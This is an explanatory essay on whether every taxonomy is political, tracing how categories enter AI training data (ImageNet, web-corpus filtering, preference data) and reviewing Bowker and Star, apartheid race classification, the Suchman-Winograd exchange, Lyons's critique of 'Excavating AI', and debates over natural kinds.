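# Whether classification is always political, and the case for auditing AI training data

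## How categories enter training data

A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for what belongs in each and how they nest. Librarians use taxonomies to shelve books, biologists to sort organisms, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to organise the pictures and text from which their systems learn. Anyone who draws up a taxonomy must decide what to include, what to leave out and where each thing belongs, and many scholars conclude that every taxonomy is therefore political. Some of them add that developers should document their training data and open it to audit. Some critics respond that good categories fit the facts, and others that examining the data is a poor way to find out what an AI system does.

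How categories enter training data is easiest to see in a dataset of labelled pictures, where the categories are explicit. It is harder to see in the web text used to train chatbots, because nobody labels that text page by page.

### The layers of a labelled dataset

In supervised learning, a developer gives a program many examples with the right answer attached and adjusts the program until its answers match the ones given. The adjusted program is the model. A model that tells apples from oranges needs thousands of pictures, each with the word "apple" or "orange" attached. Ciston (2025), in a field guide to machine-learning datasets, calls each such data point an instance and the attached word a label.

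Crawford and Paglen's essay *Excavating AI* distinguishes three layers in the image datasets that developers use for computer vision. The taxonomy is the whole set of categories, including any nesting among them. A category, or class, is a single group in the taxonomy, such as "apple". A labelled item is an individual picture that somebody has assigned to a category.

One of their examples is JAFFE, a 1998 dataset of photographs in which ten Japanese women make faces for the camera. At the level of the taxonomy, its makers assumed that a photograph can show emotions. They chose six emotions and a "neutral" state as the categories. Each picture then needed a label, so one face counts as angry even though the woman was posing on request. Someone can object to one of these layers without objecting to the others. For example, a person may think "anger" is a sound category and still think a given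 photograph is mislabelled.

### How a picture got into ImageNet

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) built ImageNet, the dataset that comes up most often in this debate, at Princeton University. They took its categories from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that other Princeton researchers had begun in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, one for each concept, so "auto" and "car" belong to the same set. It links the sets by the relation "is a": a chair is a seat, a seat is a piece of furniture, and so on up to "artifact". WordNet had about 80,000 sets of nouns, and the team hoped to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 pictures each.

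One of these nouns is "whippet", which the team entered into several image search engines. An engine returns at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team added more queries. WordNet defines a whippet as a small slender dog of greyhound type, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated their queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After they removed duplicates, each category had more than 10,000 candidate pictures on average, though only about one in ten search results showed what the category named.

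Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted the pictures. Each worker saw the category's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures, and selected every picture that contained the object, whatever else was in the frame. Several workers voted on each picture, with more votes for harder categories. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. For some concepts, the workers never reached a majority on any picture, and the team concluded that pictures could not easily illustrate those concepts.

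*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that ImageNet grew to 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, including 2,832 categories of people, many of them offensive. Most research has relied on a subset of 1,000 categories from a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the competition's organisers, describes the same method of searching and voting.

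As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), the search query fixes a picture's label before any worker sees it. The label comes from WordNet and the search engine, and workers can only accept or reject it. They are asked whether the picture shows a whippet, for example, without knowing which other categories exist. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who cannot tell them apart will probably accept the wrong one. Deng and colleagues reported that 99.7% of pictures were correct in a sample of 80 categories, but that figure measures whether the named object is present, not whether another name would suit the picture better.

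### Where categories remain in unlabelled text

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is first pretrained on unlabeled text. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the text itself supplies the right answer. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with ImageNet, whose builders collected pictures to fit an explicit hierarchy, whereas a web corpus holds whatever pages pass certain filtering rules. Although the pages aren't collected to fit a taxonomy, developers still sort them before training and sort the model's answers afterwards.

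**Sources.** *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes each step in unusual detail. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It dropped sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages that an automatic classifier did not label as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion. In the final mix, web pages supply 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs nearly 14% and computer code about 7%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together supply 0.04%. These proportions differ from those of the collected data because the team repeated code, using about three times as many tokens as it had collected, and used little more than half of its web text.

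Companies that keep their data private describe their choices in more general terms. OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, writes that it excludes sites that mainly aggregate personal information, along with sites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material.

**Quality.** Developers of most leading models also score pages with a "quality" classifier, according to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025). The developer collects examples of good texts and of poor or ordinary ones, trains a small classifier to tell them apart, runs it over the whole corpus and keeps the pages with high scores. The meaning of quality so depends on the examples. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) gives Wikipedia pages as typical good examples and spam as typical bad ones. For *Olmo 3*, the good examples were mostly instructions with answers and conversations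 with chatbots, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. These were contrasted with a sample of general web text. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that Wettig and colleagues tested, approximates a language model's ratings of how educational a page is.

Even "likeness to the good examples" is a loose description of what these classifiers select for. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* argues that they favour texts far from the bulk of the poor set, and so work largely by removing bad pages.

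**Harm.** A filter for harmful text needs a category of harm, and developers have approached this in different ways. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight strategies. Some teams flag any sentence that contains a word on a list. Others block whole sites, run a toxicity classifier trained on examples of hate speech, or apply their own safety policy. Several early teams instead took their text from sources they trusted, such as Wikipedia. The paper's experiments show that the choice of strategy affects which people the remaining text mentions.

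Training data for the newest commercial models goes through similar sorting. OpenAI lists quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering for the public datasets behind GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic mentions "deduplication and classification" for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

After filtering, someone has to decide how much of each kind of text to use. Wettig and colleagues drew up 24 topics and 24 formats for this purpose. They looked at existing web directories, drafted definitions, had a large language model apply these to sample pages, and revised them after reading the results. Where the model could not distinguish comment sections from discussion forums, they merged the two. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce the large model's labels and used it to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

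To find a good mixture, the same team trained 512 very small models on different proportions of the categories. It used the results to fit a formula that predicts how well a model trained on any given mixture will do on a chosen test. The best mixture depended on the test. For MMLU, which tests knowledge across many subjects, it drew heavily on science and technology. For HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, it favoured tutorials and pages about home, hobbies and fashion. *Olmo 3* combined the 24 topics with 20 quality tiers, which made 480 bins, and repeated the best pages up to seven times.

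*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes a more elaborate scheme for 23.6 billion web documents. It formally defines a taxonomy as a finite set T = {C₁, …, Cₖ}, in which each Cᵢ has a finite, non-empty set of labels Lᵢ. Every document receives one primary label from each Lᵢ and may receive a second, different one. (The definition calls each Cᵢ a "category", but it is a dimension of sorting, such as subject or educational level. The labels are categories in the ordinary sense.) Because the primary label is required, a page that fits none of the labels still receives one, unless the designers have included a label for leftovers. For subject matter, the company borrowed a public-domain relative of the Dewey Decimal System, in which 5 is science, 51 mathematics and 512 algebra.

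After pretraining, developers use post-training to shape how a model responds. In a common form of post-training, a person or another model compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and the developer trains the model towards answers of that kind. Each pair of answers is a labelled item, with "better" as the label. The categories are in the guidelines that raters use to decide whether to reward, say, a helpful answer or a cautious one. Post-training for *Olmo 3* included direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on such pairs. OpenAI lists material from "human trainers" among the data for GPT-5.6, but does not specify there how much of it consists of comparisons.

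### Three meanings of "political"

Crawford and Paglen write that every layer of a training set is "infused with politics". The phrase can express three separate claims, and a reader may accept one and reject another.

A classification is *underdetermined* when the facts alone do not settle it and somebody has to choose. Wettig and colleagues filed cooking recipes under "Tutorials". Recipes do give instructions, but they would also fit a category called "Recipes". The team wanted a short list of categories with a reasonable number of pages in each, and there were too few recipes for a category of their own.

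A classification is *value-laden* when it rests at least partly on an aim other than truth, prediction or explanation, such as fairness, welfare or profit. For example, the *Olmo 3* team had to decide which PDFs with personal details to remove. A conference paper gives its authors' names and employers, and a bank statement may give the same details about a customer. The team kept the papers and removed the statements, based on whether people produce that type of document for the public. This test protects privacy but does not assess how well a model could learn from the text.

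In the strict sense, a classification is *political* when it affects people's standing, benefits or power in ways they could reasonably dispute. Until 1972, the Library of Congress filed books on gay and lesbian themes under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes". It changed the heading after a sustained campaign by an American Library Association task force, as Crawford and Paglen recount. The heading was political in this sense because it grouped gay and lesbian people with criminals, and librarians disputed it.

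Many writers use "political" more loosely than this. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether having to choose always involves values, and whether values always involve politics in the strict sense.

### Documentation, data audits and model audits

*Documentation*, one of the proposed remedies, is a written account of a dataset's purpose, sources, categories, processing and limits, usually by the people who made it. Its best-known form is the datasheet, a standard list of questions proposed by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on the language model Salamandra, includes a completed datasheet. It reports that the team dropped every web document with a quality score below 0.8, used a separate score to filter harmful and adult content, and did not keep the raw data. Readers can learn the threshold from the datasheet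 but have to trust that the team applied it.

A *data audit* checks a dataset's contents, categories or provenance against a stated standard. Provenance means where the data came from, who collected it and on what terms, and what has happened to it since. Tsipras and colleagues audited 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each competition category. They asked new workers to choose among several plausible labels and used the majority's judgement as the standard. More than a fifth of the pictures (2,156) contained objects from two or more categories. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was not the one ImageNet had labelled.

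A *model audit* examines what a trained model does, and the auditor doesn't need to see the training data. Developers run similar tests on their own products. OpenAI, for instance, compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model on difficult requests, some from real use and some from people trying to provoke unsafe answers.

Suppose many of the pictures labeled "whippet" in ImageNet actually showed greyhounds. A reader of the documentation would learn that the pictures came from search engines and that workers confirmed them. An auditor who examined the data would find the mislabeled pictures. An auditor who examined only the model might notice that it calls greyhounds whippets, but would not know whether the mislabeled pictures or something else in the training caused the error.

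## The view that every taxonomy is political

Crawford and Paglen, a media scholar and an artist, write that "all taxonomies or classificatory systems are political". They treat this as something other fields have long shown, and the first book they cite for it is about diseases, nurses and race laws. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, examined how institutions build categories and what then happens to the people sorted into them. They do not number the steps of their argument, but it amounts to this:

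1. A taxonomy has to include some things, exclude others and put each thing somewhere.
2. Each of these choices favours some point of view over another.
3. Institutions make the choices binding on people who had no part in them.
4. Once the categories are in daily use, people stop noticing that anybody chose them.
5. Therefore every taxonomy is political.

Every taxonomy must leave something out. Bowker and Star describe an ideal classification as one that follows consistent principles, never puts one thing in two places and covers its whole field. They found no working system that met these conditions. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a worldwide list for recording illness and death, originally had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the census sheets of the time. By 1927, a manual on deaths with several causes listed some 8,300 terms, which could combine in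 34 million ways. A complete guide for doctors would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each, so somebody had to decide which differences between deaths to ignore.

Bowker and Star write that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another." They call this inescapable, and "not bad, but dangerous". Suppose two clerks enter records in the same medical database. One regards abortion as a crime and leaves it out, and the other enters it as a routine procedure. Someone who later counts abortions for a court case will get a figure that mixes the two views, with no sign that it does.

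Even the number of categories can favour one side. At a health insurer that Star studied, doctors wanted many narrow categories so that they could bill for each procedure separately, while administrators wanted fewer and broader ones to save work. Hospitals usually included nursing in the price of a room, so nursing researchers in Iowa drew up a list of 336 things that nurses do. The list made nurses' work visible, but also easier for managers to monitor.

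A category binds people when something they need depends on it. American psychoanalysts had to describe their patients in the terms of the standard psychiatric manual because insurers would not pay otherwise, even though the manual's approach was foreign to their own. One academic and her analyst went through the possible diagnoses together and chose "obsessive-compulsive" because it sounded serious enough for the insurer and they thought no university would hold it against her.

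The last premise is that a category stays on the form out of habit after the records of the committees that argued over it have been archived. Bowker and Star add that people may then change the world to fit the category. If hospitals record only physical symptoms and offer only physical treatments, schizophrenia can appear in the records only as a chemical imbalance in the brain. The records then seem to confirm the classification that shaped them.

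### Race classification under apartheid

Bowker and Star pair the ICD, whose politics are easy to miss, with racial classification in South Africa, where the politics were overt. The National Party came to power there in 1948 and soon set out to give every person an official race. The *Population Registration Act* (1950) had to cover everybody, so it made one race out of the people left over, defining a "coloured person" as anyone who was neither white nor "native". According to the clauses reprinted in *Divide and Rule*, from the South African History Archive (SAHA), a white person was someone who "in appearance obviously is, or who is generally accepted as" white. A native was someone who was, or was generally accepted as, a member of an "aboriginal race or tribe of Africa". Bowker and Star count Asians as a fourth group.

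A person's race determined where they could live and work, which schools they could attend and whom they could marry. Black South Africans over sixteen had to carry a passbook and could not stay in a white area for more than 72 hours without permission.

Officials took most people's race from the 1951 census returns. For doubtful cases they used what Bowker and Star call a mixture of appearance and "general acceptance and repute". They at first ruled out descent, presumably because nearly all white South Africans had some traceable black ancestry. Officials initially went largely by appearance, but by 1960 the test had become acceptance, according to SAHA's *An appalling "science"*. In 1958 the *Cape Times* reported a minister's claim that the law was removing uncertainty. At the end of 1961, the paper reported that at least 20,000 people in the Cape Peninsula still did not know whether they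 were officially white or coloured.

The methods were crude. Officials examined skin, eyes, hair and bone structure, and sometimes called barbers as witnesses. In the "pencil test", a person had to bend over with a pencil in their hair, and if it stayed, officials judged the hair too thick to be a coloured person's. Some officials felt people's earlobes, on the theory that Africans had softer ones, or asked people whether they ate porridge and slept on the floor. Bowker and Star see two ways of sorting here. The law called for exact categories with no overlap, but officials judged by resemblance to a typical case. Officials could use whichever suited them, which gave them more power over the person they were classifying.

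Anyone who objected had thirty days to appeal and then waited fourteen months on average. Meanwhile, a child who claimed to be white could not attend a white school, and attending a coloured school could later count as evidence of being coloured. One Cape Town family learned in 1961 that they were officially coloured. The eldest daughter had to postpone her marriage to a white man, and her sister studied by correspondence for eight years. The family won their appeal after a stranger lent them the money for it.

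About 100,000 people applied for a change of race, and few succeeded. Of the 795 people who changed race in 1984, 518 went from coloured to white and 89 from black to coloured. Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician with a coloured father and a white mother, was first classified as white, then as coloured, and was reclassified again as he married women of different races and moved between neighbourhoods. At fifty he received papers for his fifth classification, which made him and his Asian wife both coloured, so they could legally live together with their children.

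The facts did not settle these classifications. A South African legal scholar found in 1967 that the courts had upheld the reclassification board in only one of ten reported cases that depended on a person's race. These cases were hardly typical, since appeals were expensive, but in them judges and officials repeatedly disagreed when applying the same definitions to the same people.

Apartheid fits the first three premises closely, and its categories were political in the strict sense because they decided people's standing and rights. It fits the premise about invisibility less well. The government presented separation as common sense and held its hearings in secret, but the categories appeared on passbooks and park benches. A classification can therefore be political even when everyone can see it. The invisibility premise better explains why people so rarely challenge duller classifications.

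### Who makes the categories

Most institutions that impose categories have much less power than the South African state. Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, made a similar case about office software. The Coordinator, designed by Terry Winograd, Fernando Flores and colleagues, was a message system based on speech act theory, a philosophical account of speaking as a way of doing things, such as promising or requesting. Before sending a message, the user chose the kind of act from a short menu, typed the content and entered how the act related in time to earlier and expected ones. The program tracked the commitments users made and warned of possible breakdowns.

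A message such as "Has anyone looked at the budget?" might be a question, a hint or an order, and the sender had to choose which label to give it. Winograd and Flores thought that people often fail to notice the commitments they make, and that clear labels would spare them unproductive conversations.

Suchman saw "an agenda of discipline and control" in it, a charge Winograd answered in print. The labels created a record that colleagues or managers could later use to hold someone to account. They also depended on a speaker's intention being complete before anybody responds, whereas studies of real conversation show speakers adjusting what they mean as listeners react. The designers had written that the program worked best where people were confident of their position and knew who had authority. Suchman concluded that it would reproduce an organisation's existing order.

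Her evidence came from the designers' writings, not from watching people use the program. In field reports she cites, users adopted some features and ignored others. So an employer can install a set of categories without getting people to follow it.

Suchman also describes categories as a means of resistance. Her example comes from a 1966 lecture by the sociologist Harvey Sacks on teenagers and cars. Adults applied the category "teenager" to young people and controlled its meaning. Some of them called themselves "hotrodders" instead. These young people had elaborate classifications of cars and drivers, decided among themselves who counted as a hotrodder, and enforced their own rules about how hotrodders should look and behave. Sacks called this a revolutionary category because its members had taken control of defining themselves.

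People who create their own category can still disadvantage others. In 1997 the United States government decided to let people choose more than one race on official forms, including the census. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington over the issue. As Bowker and Star recount, many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the change because they feared losing distinctions that mattered for policy. Each side had a reasonable complaint about the categories the other preferred.

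Suchman's critics asked whether she thought the politics lay in the categories or in what people did with them. Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, replied that the politics lay mainly in who makes categories for whom, and with what aims. She agreed that categories can enable people as well as constrain them, and described herself as "deeply undecided" on whether the categories themselves "have politics". Her argument is therefore narrower than Crawford and Paglen's. It counts against categories that some people impose on others for their supposed improvement, and leaves open whether a group's categories for its own use are political.

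### Placement in a catalogue

A taxonomy can include a group of people and still wrong them by where it puts them. The Library of Congress, for example, already held gay and lesbian books, but campaigners objected to the heading those books shared with sexual crimes. In 1971, a year before the heading changed, Sanford Berman published *Prejudices and Antipathies*, a tract on the library's subject headings for people. Crawford and Paglen refer readers to it for the politics of the catalogue.

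Placement matters in a library because readers find books by following headings and shelf numbers. Librarians can add a second classification without changing the first. Bowker and Star give the example of a local librarian who puts bestsellers on a separate shelf and locks away pornographic or valuable books. The catalogue numbers stay the same, but some books become easier to get than others.

Crawford and Paglen find the same kind of problem in ImageNet. Its hierarchy put "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", which came under "sensualist", so a term for people's bodies ended up among terms for their sexual behaviour. Elsewhere the hierarchy divided adult bodies into male and female only. ImageNet's makers wanted names for objects, but they also inherited this arrangement of people from WordNet, where others had made it for a dictionary. In this respect the fourth premise fits ImageNet better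 than it fits apartheid.

### People as pictures

By Crawford and Paglen's count, the ImageNet categories of people with the most pictures were "gal" (1,664), "grandfather" (1,662), "dad" (1,643) and "chief executive officer" (1,614). Some other categories were based on race or nationality, from "Alaska Native" to "Zulu", and some on occupation. Others were judgemental, such as "bad person", "failure", "hypocrite" and "nonperson". A child in sunglasses was labelled a failure and a loser, a pregnant woman asleep on a plane a snob, and a young woman lying on a beach towel a kleptomaniac.

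Many of these words are insulting, but Crawford and Paglen's main objection is that a picture can't show what the categories name. People can recognize an apple by sight, but not a debtor. ImageNet even had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although rank isn't visible in a person's face. They compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from facial features. Having workers vote on the labels didn't solve the problem, because they could judge whether a picture showed a whippet but not whether a woman on a towel steals.

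The ImageNet competition left these labels out, so most research never used them. To show how a model trained on them would behave, Crawford and Paglen commissioned *ImageNet Roulette*, a website whose model was trained only on the person categories. A visitor uploaded a photograph, a program found the face, and the model returned it with an often offensive label. They write that this was "by design". The website showed that a model trained on insulting labels will apply them to strangers. It was not evidence that any company's product did so, because the artists had chosen the training data to produce the effect.

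Datasets made specifically for faces raise the same problem in a less shocking form. UTKFace, from the University of Tennessee, has more than 20,000 faces, each labeled with an estimated age from 0 to 116, a gender (0 for male, 1 for female) and one of five races: White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". Crawford and Paglen compare this scheme with apartheid's. The categories are similar, and both schemes include a group for people left over, but the consequences were very different because UTKFace's labels did not determine where anyone could live. The comparison would become closer if police or employers used a system trained on those labels to make decisions about people.

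IBM created Diversity in Faces after critics showed that its software often failed to recognise people with darker skin. The company collected almost a million pictures from Flickr and aimed for an even spread of skin tone, facial structure, age and gender. IBM also measured facial symmetry and skull shape. Three online workers guessed the age and gender of the person in each picture, and could only choose male or female. Crawford and Paglen object that skull measurement was a favourite tool of nineteenth-century race science, and that equal numbers in each category are not the same as fairness. They also argue that software that recognises everyone equally well mainly makes surveillance more efficient.

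From these examples Crawford and Paglen conclude that there is "no easy technical 'fix'", whether by changing the mix of people, deleting offensive words or balancing skin tones. They say that training data cannot be built from a neutral position, and that collecting and labelling pictures is a form of politics. IBM's dataset is good evidence for part of this, since adding more faces to a two-gender scheme doesn't change the scheme. But a partial fix can still be worth making. Deleting "kleptomaniac" prevents later users of the dataset from applying the word to a stranger on a beach, even if the remaining categories also reflect somebody's choices. ImageNet's makers had begun to remove pictures of people in 2019, and Crawford and Paglen complained that deleting a dataset also destroys the evidence of how it worked.

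### Lyons's criticism of the essay

Michael Lyons was one of the three researchers who made JAFFE, the set of pictures of Japanese women's facial expressions. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), he objected to Crawford and Paglen's description of the dataset and to their use of the pictures. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), he went through their description almost sentence by sentence.

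Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognise emotions. They also argued that it relied on the assumptions that its list of emotions was complete and that a face reliably reveals them. Lyons denies all of this. The team photographed the women in 1996 to test a mathematical model of how people perceive faces. Sixty Japanese women then rated the pictures on a five-point scale for each of six words, such as "anger" and "fear". Each picture therefore comes with six average ratings as well as the name of the expression the team had asked for. The dataset also comes with a warning that the expressions are "never pure expressions of one emotion".

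The ratings support Lyons. For pictures posed as fear, "fear" received the highest rating in only 25% of cases, behind "surprise" at 31% and "disgust" at 28%. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans classified one of the anger poses as anger. The team would have had little reason to collect six ratings for each face if it believed each face revealed one emotion.

Lyons is less persuasive about what became of the data. He acknowledges that other researchers made JAFFE a popular benchmark for programs that classify expressions. The first such study, which Lyons co-wrote, trained a neural network on the names of the requested poses. Training a program this way ignores the six ratings and puts each face in a single category, much as Crawford and Paglen describe. Crawford and Paglen wrongly attributed these assumptions to the dataset's makers, but later users did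 treat it as a set of labelled emotions, despite the written warning. Bowker and Star would expect something close to this as a classification passes from its makers to people who know less about it.

Lyons says that Crawford and Paglen made a taxonomic mistake of their own by calling every collection a "training set". Researchers made JAFFE in a laboratory, with volunteers who knew what they were agreeing to. Other datasets consist of pictures gathered from the web, often without the knowledge of the people in them. The distinction matters for consent, the subject of Lyons's other complaint.

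Crawford and Paglen criticise the use of people's photographs without their knowledge. Yet in 2019 they showed more than a hundred JAFFE pictures at the Fondazione Prada, an art foundation in Milan, without asking the women in them, who had agreed only to non-commercial scientific use. Visitors' photographs of the faces spread online, and an image agency put a picture of one woman on sale. Lyons reports that the artists and the foundation defended the exhibition as non-commercial scientific research. Crawford had also said in an interview that people who recognised themselves could have their faces removed. Lyons answers that consent must come first, and points out that the exhibition charged for entry and sold a catalogue. The terms of use support Lyons's complaint, though it has no bearing on whether categories are political.

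Lyons wrote that Crawford and Paglen had not acknowledged the errors as of 2020. They later republished the essay almost unchanged, including in the journal *AI & Society*. Lyons reports that the article had been retracted from the journal's website by July 2021, though it was still available elsewhere.

Lyons still shares their doubts about technical fixes, but for a different reason. Even if engineers and humanities scholars together solved every problem with the categories, a surveillance system would still give the people watching power over the people they watch. On this view, face recognition is political mostly because of how it is used, and better categories would do little to change that.

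### From these cases to all taxonomies

Nearly all of these examples are about sorting people, and most of the authors chose them because something had gone wrong. They are strong evidence that classifications of people are often political, but weaker evidence about taxonomies in general.

Bowker and Star saw this difficulty. They started with the ICD rather than already contested psychiatric diagnoses because they hoped a less contested case would show that "all category systems are moral and political entities". The ICD is a harder test of that claim than apartheid, but it still records how people die, and governments and insurers act on the results.

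The view is much harder to defend for the folders they list from one of their own computers, including "fun", "misc." and "teaching stuff to do". Somebody chose these categories, and they suit one person's habits better than another's, but they bind nobody else, and it is difficult to see whose standing or power they affect. Crawford and Paglen likewise allow that "apple" and "apple butter" might seem "reasonably uncontroversial". Such categories are underdetermined and perhaps value-laden, but hardly political in the strict sense. The premise that institutions make categories binding is true of many taxonomies but not all.

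One reply is to use "political" more broadly. Bowker and Star argue that even choosing a video format or classifying seeds has moral weight, because such decisions create jobs in some places and destroy them in others. This is a reasonable point about standards that whole industries share. But if every choice with winners and losers counts as political, calling something political no longer distinguishes a seed catalogue from a race register, and readers still have to ask how much harm each does and to whom.

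A better reply is that harmless categories can acquire consequences later. While serving on a hiring committee, Bowker and Star searched the web for an applicant's email address and also found messages the applicant had written in online discussion groups, including a group about a recreational interest. The people who named that group were only sorting conversations. The committee happened to think better of the applicant for it, but another committee might not have. This supports the more modest claim that almost any taxonomy can become political once somebody uses it to make decisions about people.

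Some disputes about categories, however, are factual. In 1996 a newspaper reported that researchers were divided over whether rats, mice and guinea pigs had a common ancestor that would justify calling them all rodents. The two sides were arguing about which animals had descended from which, one relying on fossils and the other on DNA. Bowker and Star note that biologists can have a personal stake in such matters, since those who divide animals into more species have more chances to get one named after them. But the animals' ancestry does not depend on what biologists stand to gain.

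## The view that good categories answer to facts and to shared tasks

Three independent arguments count against the claim that every taxonomy is political. The first is that people who work together need common categories. The second is that some groupings, such as the chemical elements, support many conclusions no matter who does the grouping. The third is that a category can be wrong because it leads people to expect things that don't happen.

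### Shared categories and coordination

Winograd helped design The Coordinator, a message program that keeps a record of commitments. Suchman had compared this record to a bookkeeper's ledger. In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) accepted the comparison and used it to argue against her.

His grandfather started a small business early in the twentieth century. He paid for purchases with money from his pocket and put the money from sales back into it. This worked well enough with an employee or two, although he became a little more cautious about employees pocketing money. As the business grew, he had to keep track of how much came in and went out, and for what. The tax authorities also wanted records.

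If every business invented its own accounting procedures, each could adapt them to its circumstances, but two firms could not match their accounts or easily carry out a deal. Winograd thinks the same is true of messages about work. People who see each other every day can sort out what a vague remark meant, but an organisation with 10,000 employees around the world and thousands of suppliers can't rely on that, so it needs labels that people far away will understand in the same way. Winograd concludes that a large organisation has to impose some standard, and that its choice is how to do this well.

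He also said the labels were never meant to describe conversation completely. He thought no theory could do that, and that this one only had to be useful. A choreographer who writes down a dance in Laban's notation can still study the dance in other ways. Programmers need explicit categories because computers cannot work with anything else.

Winograd conceded three points to Suchman:

1. Explicit labels suit some kinds of work better than others. His colleagues had much more success with them in managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than among researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. People tend to welcome such a system where it replaces a jumble of paper forms, and to resent it where their work had little formal structure before.
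2. A description of people's work succeeds only if those people help to produce it. By then, Action Technologies was selling a visual design tool meant to let employees take part in describing their own work.
3. It is dangerous to believe that any set of labels captures what a situation means to the people in it. A bookkeeper would make a similar mistake by assuming that a spreadsheet, because it adds up correctly, had solved every accounting problem.

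The bookkeeping example is a good one, but it only partly supports Winograd's view. His grandfather needed records to coordinate trade with others, but also for control, since he had begun to watch his employees and the state wanted its taxes.

In her 1995 rejoinder, Suchman did not dispute that categories are useful, or even essential to social order, but she asked who decides what counts as useful. Winograd had written that The Coordinator's goal was to make coordination within an organisation effective. Suchman answered that there is no single measure of effectiveness. The members of an organisation have different interests, and some have more say than others. If the program halved the time employees take to answer requests, their manager might call it a success while the employees felt they had lost control of their day.

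Suchman did not think managers' aims were illegitimate. She objected to presenting them as everybody's aims, because that hides other people's concerns. She also cited Langdon Winner's argument that the bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York, let cars pass under them but not city buses, which kept out people who depended on public transport, whatever the designers had intended. One of her critics had asked about missionaries who banned native names, and whether it was the new categories or the ban that disinherited later generations. Suchman replied that it was both.

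Winograd and Suchman are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Winograd's second concession grants a say to the people whom the categories describe, which is much of what Suchman wanted. They still disagree about whether an organisation has a common goal by which to judge its categories. Sometimes people do share one. A buyer and a seller, for example, want different prices, but both need their accounts to match.

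On Winograd's argument, then, imposing common categories is not in itself political in the strict sense, since everyone may gain from them. The argument does not rule out the other two senses. Many accounting systems would coordinate trade equally well, so the facts do not settle which one to use, and the reasons for choosing one are mostly practical aims such as saving time. Any particular scheme may also still be political, because a standard can help everyone and still help some people much more than others.

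### Groupings that different inquirers would share

People created accounting categories because they needed them, but gold differed from lead long before anyone needed to tell them apart. Philosophers call a category a "natural kind" if it reflects the structure of the world and not only the interests of the people who use it. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, contrasts scientific categories such as bosons, a class of particles, with "animals born on a Tuesday". A physicist who learns that a particle is a boson can infer a good deal about how it will behave, whereas learning that a cow was born on a Tuesday supports almost no other inferences about the cow.

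The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an influential explanation of this difference. He suggested that in some domains, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties that help sustain one another, so an observer who finds a few of these properties will probably find the others too.

Realists hold that some facts about which kinds are natural do not depend on people's aims, concepts or mental abilities. Franklin-Hall illustrates this by supposing that humans had developed different characteristics, but that the planets, mountains and particles were exactly as they are. A realist would say that the natural kinds outside the human world would be the same as now, while an anti-realist would say they could be different.

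A realist can accept several correct classifications of the same things, such as one that groups organisms by ancestry and another that groups them by form. Scientists may still have to choose between classifications, but realism implies that some choices are mistakes. Mendeleev's periodic table is a strong case, because he proposed it without any great advance in understanding how the elements behave, and people still say that it reflects a natural order. A chemist who moved gold into the column with helium and neon would be making a mistake, not expressing another point of view. This is a problem for Bowker and Star's premise that every category favours one point of view over another.

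Human affairs are harder to classify than elements. Khalidi's *Natural Categories and Human Kinds* (2013) opens with a list of kinds that people recognise, from protons and viruses to child abuse, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and refugees. Khalidi thinks social scientists can discover natural kinds, but only if they follow epistemic purposes, such as explanation and prediction, and are not diverted by other purposes. Ahn's *How Non-Epistemic Values Can Be Epistemically Beneficial in Scientific Classification* (2020) quotes Khalidi as calling value-driven revision of categories "the largest obstacle to the discovery of natural kinds in the social sciences".

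The philosopher Paul Griffiths raised a similar worry in 2004. He calls a category a normative kind if its members belong together because of how people judge them, rather than because the category helps describe or explain behaviour. For example, many parents once regarded physical punishment as good discipline. As attitudes towards children changed, people came to see it as abuse, and the category of child abuse expanded. The change may have been morally right, but it need not have made the category better at predicting anything. Griffiths asks what happens to a category that has to serve both science and moral judgement.

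Khalidi's example is Wisconsin's 1997 "Cocaine Mom" law, which extended the idea of abuse to an "unborn child" whose mother drinks heavily or takes drugs. Khalidi suspects its supporters mainly wanted to express moral disapproval. Suppose a researcher uses official records of child abuse to study why some parents become violent. If the records start to include women who drank during pregnancy, a pattern that held among violent parents may weaken or disappear, even though those parents haven't changed.

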